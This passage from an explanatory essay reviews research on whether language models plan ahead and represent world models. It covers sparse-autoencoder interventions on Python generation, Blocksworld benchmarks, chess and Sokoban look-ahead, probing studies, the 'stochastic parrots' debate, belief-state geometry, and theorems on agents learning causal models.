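All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states distinguish the unused route from the decoy. But the model could produce this result without comparing alternatives before choosing. If it starts by finding every point connected to the goal, it will find part of both correct routes and none of the decoy. Mutual information also can't show whether the model uses the information in its hidden states.

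### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the study in which Gemma-2-2B seemed to improvise its rhyme, does include interventions. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network similar to a transcoder. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it passes two tests:

1. The later token is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
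2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

In the study, a case counts as improvisation if suppression has an effect only directly before the later token. Cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, or where suppression produces gibberish, count as undecided.

The study applied these tests to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could classify none of the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python has the index 1. The correct code is roughly

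sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

A feature active at "sorted" promoted "1". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket after "marks" instead of writing a comma, so the code sorted the pairs by their first element. In another problem, where the correct formula was n(n+1)(n+2)/6, suppressing features that promoted "2" made the model try a recursive function instead, which failed.

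These examples fit the idea that the model writes the comma because it plans to specify an index. But the second test is easy to pass. Suppressing any feature that helps produce the comma would also remove "1", because the index has no place to appear once the bracket is closed. The evidence for a plan therefore rests on the first test, that the feature promotes "1". The study reports that some features passed both tests even though most of the tokens they promoted were unrelated to the task. In both examples, the earliest such feature was also in the network's first layer, where the model has done little to work out what the program needs. For the formula, it was active at the word "find" in the problem statement. Suppressing equally strong features that promote unrelated tokens would be a useful comparison.

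The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the formula, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. Suppressing the minus-sign features corrected the answer. The study concludes that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create planning. However, the planning problems may have been harder, and the selection favoured the tuned model because all 60 problems were chosen from those it had solved.

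### Does training reward looking ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen argue that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, drawing on *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. The argument is based on teacher forcing, in which the training text always supplies the correct preceding words.

The path task shows how this could weaken the pressure to plan. To produce 1 5 7 2, the model has to look ahead only when it chooses 5 over 9. When it is trained to predict the next point, the text already includes the 5, so the model can find 7 by looking for a connection that contains 5. Most of the training therefore rewards following connections, which doesn't help the model choose between 5 and 9.

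Teacher forcing leaves some pressure to look ahead. As the experiments with myopic training show, an error at a later token can still improve the hidden states before it. It can't change the earlier words, because they are fixed. Ordinary training can thus reward a model for storing information it will need, but not for writing something that makes its own later task easier. The exception is text whose author already made such a choice. Whoever wrote "an accountant" knew the noun before writing the article, so a model that guesses the noun will predict the article better.

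One proposed remedy is to train models to predict several tokens at once. In the path experiments, training models to predict two tokens at once raised the share of long-path problems solved from 60 to 85 percent. These problems had two correct routes and one decoy, so a model that picked a route at random and followed it without error would solve about 67 percent of them. Only the model trained to predict two tokens beat that rate. On short paths, however, single-token training worked slightly better, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two methods in how far ahead the hidden states looked.

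There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it encourages planning, but they didn't test this. Dong and colleagues could predict the length of a response and the number of reasoning steps more accurately from chat models than from base models, but they gave the two kinds of model different prompts. Chat models have usually had other further training too, so comparing them with base models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one by showing it correct solutions and the other by rewarding its own successful attempts, and then intervene on the hidden states of both.

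## Do models represent states, goals and steps when solving planning problems?

In the experiments on rhymes and articles, models had to prepare for only one word. In most of computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A system that does this by looking ahead has to represent the current state, the goal and at least some of the steps in between. These problems are also useful because a program can check whether a plan works.

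### Blocksworld and its disguise

The best-known planning problem, Blocksworld, is about stacking blocks on a table. A hand moves one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose an orange block stands on a red one, with a blue block beside them, and the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on orange. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack orange from red
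2. Put down orange
3. Pick up blue
4. Stack blue on orange
5. Pick up red
6. Stack red on blue

Putting red on blue right after the second action would meet part of the goal, but blue would then be stuck under red and couldn't go onto orange. To avoid this mistake, a planner has to consider what it will need to do later.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) included 600 Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models. Models' training data may include text about stacking blocks, so PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". Unstacking one block from another might therefore be written as "feast object c from object a". The prompt gives all the rules in these terms. Conventional planning programs ignore the names, so both versions are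 equally easy for them. Another version replaces the names with random strings.

| Model | Ordinary names (% solved) | Misleading names (% solved) | Random names (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 62.6 | – | – |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

The Llama result comes from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and the o1-preview results from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was probably matching patterns, because changing names should not affect reasoning. GPT-4 also had trouble keeping track of states. Given a starting position and a list of legal actions, it described the resulting position correctly 31.8 percent of the time.

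### Plans from newer models

These scores are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools. The conventional planners, LAMA and the competition winner Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

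| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have recalled how to solve them. It never recognised the other four. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore can't explain why it did so well on the tasks with random names.

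However, a long valid plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block. The plan may be longer than necessary, but Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In Sokoban, a game where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

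### Does fixed computation rule out search?

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's creators, has long argued that language models can't plan on their own. The amount of computation a model does for each token depends on the length of the text before it, but not on how hard the problem is. Yet two planning problems of the same length can require very different amounts of search, and for some kinds of problem the search can grow exponentially with size. Kambhampati concludes that a system whose computation per token doesn't vary with difficulty can't be doing principled search, and must instead retrieve something similar to what it has seen. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* argues that such "approximate retrieval alone" can't solve planning problems reliably.

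The usual reply is that a model can write out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the network, so

longest chain of computation = layers × tokens written

A model with 100 layers computes its first token in 100 sequential steps. After it has written 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the computation behind the next token can be a million steps long. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies in theory how written reasoning can make up for a lack of layers. Its single-layer transformers learn to find a path through a tree by writing out the route back from the goal and then reversing it.

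The reply seems right. The argument also doesn't rule out search within a single token. With a fixed amount of computation, a model can't solve every problem in one pass, but it could still search a few steps ahead.

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reopened the debate by testing reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs move between pegs one at a time. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size, and giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full answer for 15 discs would have 32,767 moves and exceed the models' output limits. These objections were fair but don't explain every failure. One model solved a tower that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. However, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan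 of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so the collapse didn't reflect a fixed limit on plan length.

A model that writes out its plan may need to hold very little of it in its hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed hidden states during written reasoning and found that these states mostly supported the next few steps. On problems that combine several operations, probes could reliably read the exact final answer only in the last one or two steps. On simpler problems, early states sometimes contained rough information about the answer.

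### Decoding the next moves

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied what models represent when they don't write out their reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on 567 small Blocksworld problems. The prompt gave the starting position, the goal and the steps so far, and the model filled in the next block, as in "pick-up ___". On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the models got 61 and 63 percent of plans completely right. The researchers analysed 400 of these correct plans.

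They traced which parts of the prompt influenced each answer. The goal mattered at every step, and recent steps mattered more than early ones. Probes could also predict later steps from the hidden states, with higher accuracy for nearer steps. From the hidden states at the first step, probes predicted the sixth step with an accuracy of up to 0.51.

Guessing at random among six blocks would be right about 17 percent of the time, but the prompt makes much better guesses possible. The last step usually puts one block on another, and the goal specifies which blocks end up with something on top of them. In the example that Men and colleagues print, only two blocks do, so guessing between them would be right about half the time. They don't report a control that measures how well a probe could do from the goal alone. Their test set also had only 80 problems.

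Men and colleagues' causal experiment doesn't resolve this. They stopped the model from attending to the blocks named in earlier steps, then made one step visible again. Making only the second step visible raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They take this as evidence that the model isn't just greedily choosing the best next action. But a greedy model also needs to know which blocks have already moved, which it can learn from earlier steps. A better test would change the decoded sixth step and see whether the model chose a different first step.

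### The whole state or only what the goal requires?

A planner doesn't need to represent every detail of a situation. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) tested how much of a situation language models represent. In their task, an agent walks along a row of containers and moves objects until the containers' contents match a description. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and the goal is for the basket to hold only the creature. The model can choose the next action, taking the letter, without knowing that there is a coat in a crate further along.

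They distinguish three levels of detail, using ideas from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Suppose φ simplifies a state s by leaving out some of its details. The most detailed version keeps everything needed to predict what any action will do, such as where every object is. A coarser one keeps only how good each action a is in the long run:

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every a

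Q* is the greatest total reward available after taking action a. The coarsest version keeps only the best next action, π*:

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

Llama-2-13B completed about 3 percent of the simpler tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 88 percent after further training. Li, Cao and Cheung used two-layer probes to read facts about the situation from the hidden state that produces the next action. Training the model further made the probes much better at reading facts about the next step, such as which object to handle and where to go. The probes remained poor at reading where all the objects were, and barely improved. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models mostly keep the information the goal requires and drop the rest.

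But another of their results suggests that the model hasn't lost the rest. When the probe instead read the hidden states at the words for an object, it recovered the object's location with a score of about 96, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score is high partly because the prompt lists objects beside their containers. The model can still use attention to retrieve a location when it needs one, so it doesn't have to copy the whole situation into the state that produces the next action.

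This may also explain why probes recover so much of the board from Othello models. Most of an Othello board matters for deciding which moves are legal, so Othello can't show whether a model would also represent details it doesn't need.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that training on valid plans made action validity and some facts about the state linearly decodable. Sometimes the hidden states distinguished valid from invalid actions when the model's output probabilities didn't. Training on random walks, which visit more states, improved the results, as it did for the taxi models. Li, Cao and Cheung found no reliable benefit from less purposeful training sequences, so the benefit may depend on the task. Both studies measure what can be decoded but don't establish whether the models use it to plan.

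### Working back from the goal

Researchers understand planning best in small transformers trained on a single artificial task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examines one with six layers and 1.2 million parameters that finds paths through trees. The input lists the tree's connections and names a goal, and the model writes the path from the root. A simplified example is

1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, goal 5

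At the root, the model has to choose between 2 and 3, and neither connection shows which one leads to 5. Working backwards is easier because every point has only one parent. The parent of 5 is 2 and the parent of 2 is 1, so the first step is from 1 to 2.

The study presents correlational and causal evidence that the transformer works backwards from the goal. It gathers the two ends of each connection at one token position, then starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. If the goal is too far away, it also works backwards from other points in parallel and tries to join the pieces. The network therefore represents a goal and intermediate steps before it acts, within a fixed amount of computation.

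A network could look further ahead by joining longer pieces. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that can look ahead

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper also proves that training can produce this solution, but only with suitably chosen examples of written reasoning.

Without such examples, learning to look ahead is much harder. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead for most numbers of branches, but its performance fell sharply on deeper problems. On those, it still learned a rule for single steps but not the complete strategy. This result is also relevant to Blocksworld, because *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that a Blocksworld problem is equivalent to a series of searches through a similar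 kind of graph.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on maze-solving transformers because earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on directions found with probes. It identified features that represent the connections between neighbouring squares. These features describe the maze, but a plan would also need to represent the route through it.

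### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and it plays very well even without search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network couldn't.

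In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and white gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its hidden state at h4 should affect its output before the knight has moved.

They tested this with activation patching. They changed a piece so that the best move was different, and patched in hidden states from the altered position one square at a time. The measure was the log odds of the correct first move:

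log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing only the weight between these two squares, out of the head's 4,096, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing all the other weights together had much less effect. A probe given the square where the first move ended predicted where the third would end with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

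This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions. Most of the puzzles involve a capture on the square where the first move ended, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed a single line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does compare them, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

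A network may find the correct move by looking ahead but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Its late layers favoured safer moves, and steering against this preference recovered the solution in 71.7 percent of cases.

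### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning more strictly in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. By their definition, a network plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network is recurrent, unlike a transformer, and updates the same hidden state three times before each action.

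Linear probes predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes for the agent and the boxes. These routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when they were blocked. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five turns before acting.

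To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar length.

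| Layer changed | Agent's route (%) | Random vectors (%) | Box's route (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results varied a lot, but most of the differences were large. The intervention marked only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. In the published examples, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

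The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consisted mostly of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for this in a similar network, described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position, and these weights extend routes from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

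### How language models compare

| Evidence | Chess network | Sokoban agent | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can decode future actions, and controls rule out simpler explanations | Yes | Yes | Decodable after further training, but without adequate controls |
| Changing a represented future step changes the present action | Yes, by disrupting it | Yes, by writing in another route | For single words, but not for sequences of actions |
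| The network compares or revises possible plans internally | Some evidence | Yes | Not shown |
| Researchers can explain the algorithm | Partly | Largely | Only in small transformers trained on artificial tasks |

The best evidence from general language models still concerns single words and intermediate facts. Changing a model's representation of "accountant" can change whether it writes "a" or "an" beforehand, and replacing its representation of "spider" with "ant" can change the number of legs it gives in its answer. None of the Blocksworld studies here shows the equivalent, which would be that making a model represent a different fifth step changes its first four steps to prepare for it.

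Language models might not pass such a test because they are trained differently. The chess network learned to reproduce the results of a search through future moves, and the Sokoban agent learned by playing, so its own mistakes affected what happened next. Ordinary training on text involves neither process. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is closer to the Sokoban agent's training, but it also lets the model write its plan down instead of holding it internally.

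## Is it all just statistical prediction?

Sceptics can accept most of the experiments on hidden states and still doubt that language models represent anything beyond text. People write about the world, so a model that had learned only the patterns in their text would still answer many causal questions and finish many rhymes. A probe could also recover a rough map from its hidden states.

The objection that it is all just statistical prediction combines three claims, about meaning, about what explains the results, and about how researchers interpret those results. One can accept any of these and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

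### Can text alone supply meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They reason that text contains only the form of language, such as marks on a page, while meaning relates those marks to something outside language. In their best-known example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands but is very good at spotting patterns. It eventually cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. In 2021, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the slogan for this view.

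The example implies a testable prediction about performance. If models failed whenever a situation differed from those in their training text, that would support Bender and Koller's view. Correct answers about invented variables, or about stories that contradict common sense, are evidence against it.

The example also involves a claim about reference, which experiments on hidden states can't settle. Othello-GPT's internal board matches a real one, but it would match any other system with the same rules equally well. Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that there is good reason to think models can refer. People can refer to a historical figure they know almost nothing about, because other speakers have passed the name on to them. A model trained on those speakers' text might inherit the reference in the same way.

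Whether a model encodes causal structure doesn't depend on who is right about this. One of its internal states could affect two others, just as air pressure affects both barometer readings and storms, whatever the word "storm" refers to when the model writes it.

### Can associations explain the results?

Word associations in static embeddings can carry information about geography. Barenholtz found that the vectors of places further east were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the vectors of places further west were closer to those of the names of American universities. A probe could therefore estimate longitude partly from spelling. Similarly, in Othello, many small rules about neighbouring squares can largely substitute for a general understanding of the game.

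Llama-2 predicts locations better than static embeddings do. Barenholtz says this could reflect either a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or something different in kind, and that the comparison can't fully distinguish the two.

The objection becomes untestable if every regularity that helps prediction counts as an association, because no result could then count against it. Even a network that calculated orbits from Newton's laws would be using regularities in its data. To make the objection testable, the sceptic has to name a rival mechanism, such as averaged word vectors, a list of local rules, or counts of what follows the last few tokens. That mechanism is enough to explain the model's results if it does as well on the same test, but the sceptic needs a better one if it fails where the model succeeds.

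### Do researchers find what they look for?

Tagliabue and colleagues reported in 2026 that 25 open models have a "pain axis", a direction in their hidden states that separates descriptions of painful situations from other sentences. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged word vectors. A random painful sentence scored higher than a random control 85 to 88 percent of the time with the word vectors, compared with 91 to 100 percent with the language models. The language models were much better than the word vectors at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences.

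Tagliabue and colleagues also showed that such a direction depends heavily on how researchers construct it. When they subtracted control sentences that included frightening ones, the pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction, which suggests that it represents pain in particular. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine was 0.58, which suggests that it represents distress in general.

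This part of the objection gains support whenever a method finds the expected structure in a network that can't contain it. For example, unrestricted maps could match an algorithm to networks with random parameters. The same part of the objection loses support when a theory predicts a detailed pattern before anyone has looked inside the network, and researchers then find the pattern in the network but not in the controls.

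### A training goal is not a mechanism

The main reply to this objection is that "predicting the next token" describes what training rewards, not how the network makes its predictions. Suppose we score two weather programs only on how well they predict whether it will rain tomorrow. One looks up how often it has rained on that date, and the other simulates the atmosphere. Both predict rain, but we can't tell from the scoring rule which method each one uses.

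A model can represent something it was not designed to represent, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Some philosophers nevertheless draw conclusions from the goal a model was designed for. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models are designed to produce convincing text and not to represent the world at all. That may be a fair description of the design, but it doesn't show that the models don't represent the world.

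For simple sources of data, one can calculate what the best possible prediction requires. A hidden Markov model is a machine with a hidden state. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example:

- In state S₀ it emits 0 and moves to S₁.
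- In state S₁ it emits 1 and moves to S₂.
- In state S₂ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to S₀.

A typical output is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. An observer who knows these rules but starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are the observer's belief, and each token changes them:

new belief in state j = Σ (old belief in state i) × P(emit this token and move to j, from i) / total

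The total is the same sum over all states j, so that the new beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the first token is 1. Either the machine was in S₁ (weight 1/3), or it was in S₂ and happened to emit a 1 (weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). After dividing by the total of 1/2, the belief is 2/3 that the machine is now in S₂ and 1/3 that it is in S₀. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives S₀ and S₁ a probability of 1/2 each. Seeing 0 and then 1 leads to a different belief:

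| Tokens seen | Belief in S₀, S₁, S₂ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both histories give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after it. This requires at least three hidden states. With two, the belief is a single number, and the next-token odds either determine that number or never depend on it.

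A network would distinguish the two histories if it tracked the hidden state, but not if it kept only the next-token odds. A transformer doesn't have to track the hidden state, because later positions can recompute everything from the original tokens. Whether training leads it to track beliefs about that state is therefore an empirical question.

### Beliefs in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states. Each possible belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear regression from the transformer's final activations recovered this fractal, even for inputs not used to fit the regression. When the researchers randomly reassigned beliefs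 to inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give different next-token odds, so the result doesn't show that the transformer represents more than those odds. A second machine emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-token odds. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs. These distances closely matched those between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-token odds much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the hidden states from all layers to recover the beliefs, because no single layer contained them in a readable form.

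This is good evidence that next-token training can produce representations of more than the next token. It is also less open to wishful interpretation than most probing studies, because the theory specified the exact arrangement of the points. But the researchers didn't alter the representations to test whether the transformer uses them. They also say they don't know whether it updates its beliefs according to the formula. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention produces a modified version of the ideal update.

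The machines had at most five hidden states, far fewer than the number of possible situations in ordinary text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a network might handle more states by tracking separate parts independently. The researchers ran five machines at once, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into single tokens. Representing every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each machine separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in activations, compared with an expected 135 if it represented every combination. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, transformers still learned to track the machines separately first and used more dimensions only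 later.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to natural language. Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text had to infer the active direction from the words alone. A linear probe recovered the belief an ideal observer would hold about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, not from knowing how the directions follow one another.

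A second test separated the two transformers more clearly. Jerpelea averaged the hidden states for each direction, using only the text before the first switch so that traces of earlier directions couldn't affect the result. Eight items can sit on a ring in 2,520 different orders. The true order fitted the first transformer's averages best, but it fitted the other's no better than a typical order did. Still, the ring accounted for only 38 percent of the variation between the averages, and Jerpelea didn't test whether the ring affects the transformer's output.

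### What a capable agent must have learned

Another reply, based on behaviour, is that a system that does well in enough different circumstances may have had to learn how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

Suppose an agent decides whether to call boats into harbour, and does best to call them in when a storm is more likely than not. Someone pushes the barometer's needle down and tells the agent. If the agent relied only on the correlation between low readings and storms, it would call the boats in, but an agent that decides well won't do so just because the needle was pushed. Its choice reveals that the needle doesn't cause storms.

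Decisions can reveal probabilities too. Cover the barometer and tell the agent that someone will lower the air pressure with probability q, and will otherwise prevent any storm. Then

P(storm) = q × P(storm | do(low pressure))

If the agent starts calling the boats in once q passes 0.625, the last term must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt prove that, with enough such questions, we can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's score. If the agent makes small mistakes, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causes.

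The theorem assumes that the agent decides well after every change of this kind, including changes to variables it can't observe, and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. It also requires the best decision to depend on the environment and excludes some finely tuned cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They consider goals made up of as many as n steps, and an agent whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it a choice between two ways to succeed, one can find out which is more likely, and so estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

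√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 of the truth for goals of up to 11 steps, and within 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps. Longer goals require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about these probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even if they perform perfectly.

This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, that the probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents. In experiments with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely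 at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

An agent can meet these conditions without knowing every causal relationship. If air pressure and the barometer reading change within the same time step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are usually consistent with either one causing the other. An agent needs more causal knowledge to do well after someone interferes with the barometer than to achieve many goals in an undisturbed world.

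Neither theorem settles whether a given language model contains a model of its environment. Applying either one would first require showing that the language model performs well across the whole range of changes or goals, and a high average on ordinary questions doesn't show this. The taxi models, for example, produced valid routes for most ordinary journeys but often failed when forced to take detours. Ordinary training also scores each token separately, and the result for immediate goals shows that this kind of success needn't require a model of the environment. The theorems are more relevant to systems that carry out long tasks, where success depends on many actions in sequence.

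The theorems also concern the information in an agent's decisions, not the contents of its hidden states. A table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem, but Li and colleagues' proposed definition is meant to exclude such tables. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

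### Statistics or a world model?

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a table like this. Now known as Blockhead, it converses like a person by looking up replies its programmers had prepared for every possible conversation. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead wouldn't be intelligent, however good its replies, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces them. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis for language models. This hypothesis should be taken seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of random labels and language models can reproduce long passages of their training text. But Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also combine patterns from that text flexibly to produce something new.

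With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No network could store a separate answer for each, so it has to compress what it learns. But what it learns could still be rules of thumb rather than an account of how things work. Millière notes that critics long dismissed neural networks as merely statistical approximations of linguistic behaviour, and argues that careful training and causal interventions can now test what such a network has learned.

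A network can predict statistically and have a world model at the same time, so the usual choice between the two is a false one. For example, the best prediction of a hidden Markov model's output requires a particular statistic, the belief about the model's hidden state, and that belief also represents the process that produces the data. If someone calls a network "just statistical", we can't tell from the label whether the network tracks such a belief.

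But a model could predict tokens either by looking up recent ones in a table or by tracking beliefs about the hidden state. For the machine that emits 0, 1 and a random bit, any four consecutive tokens reveal the state, because they always include a 0 from S₀ followed by a 1 from S₁, and that pair can't arise in any other way. Once four tokens are available, a table with 16 rows, one for each sequence of four bits, therefore predicts as well as an observer who tracks beliefs. For Mess3, no table based on a fixed number of recent tokens can match that observer's predictions.

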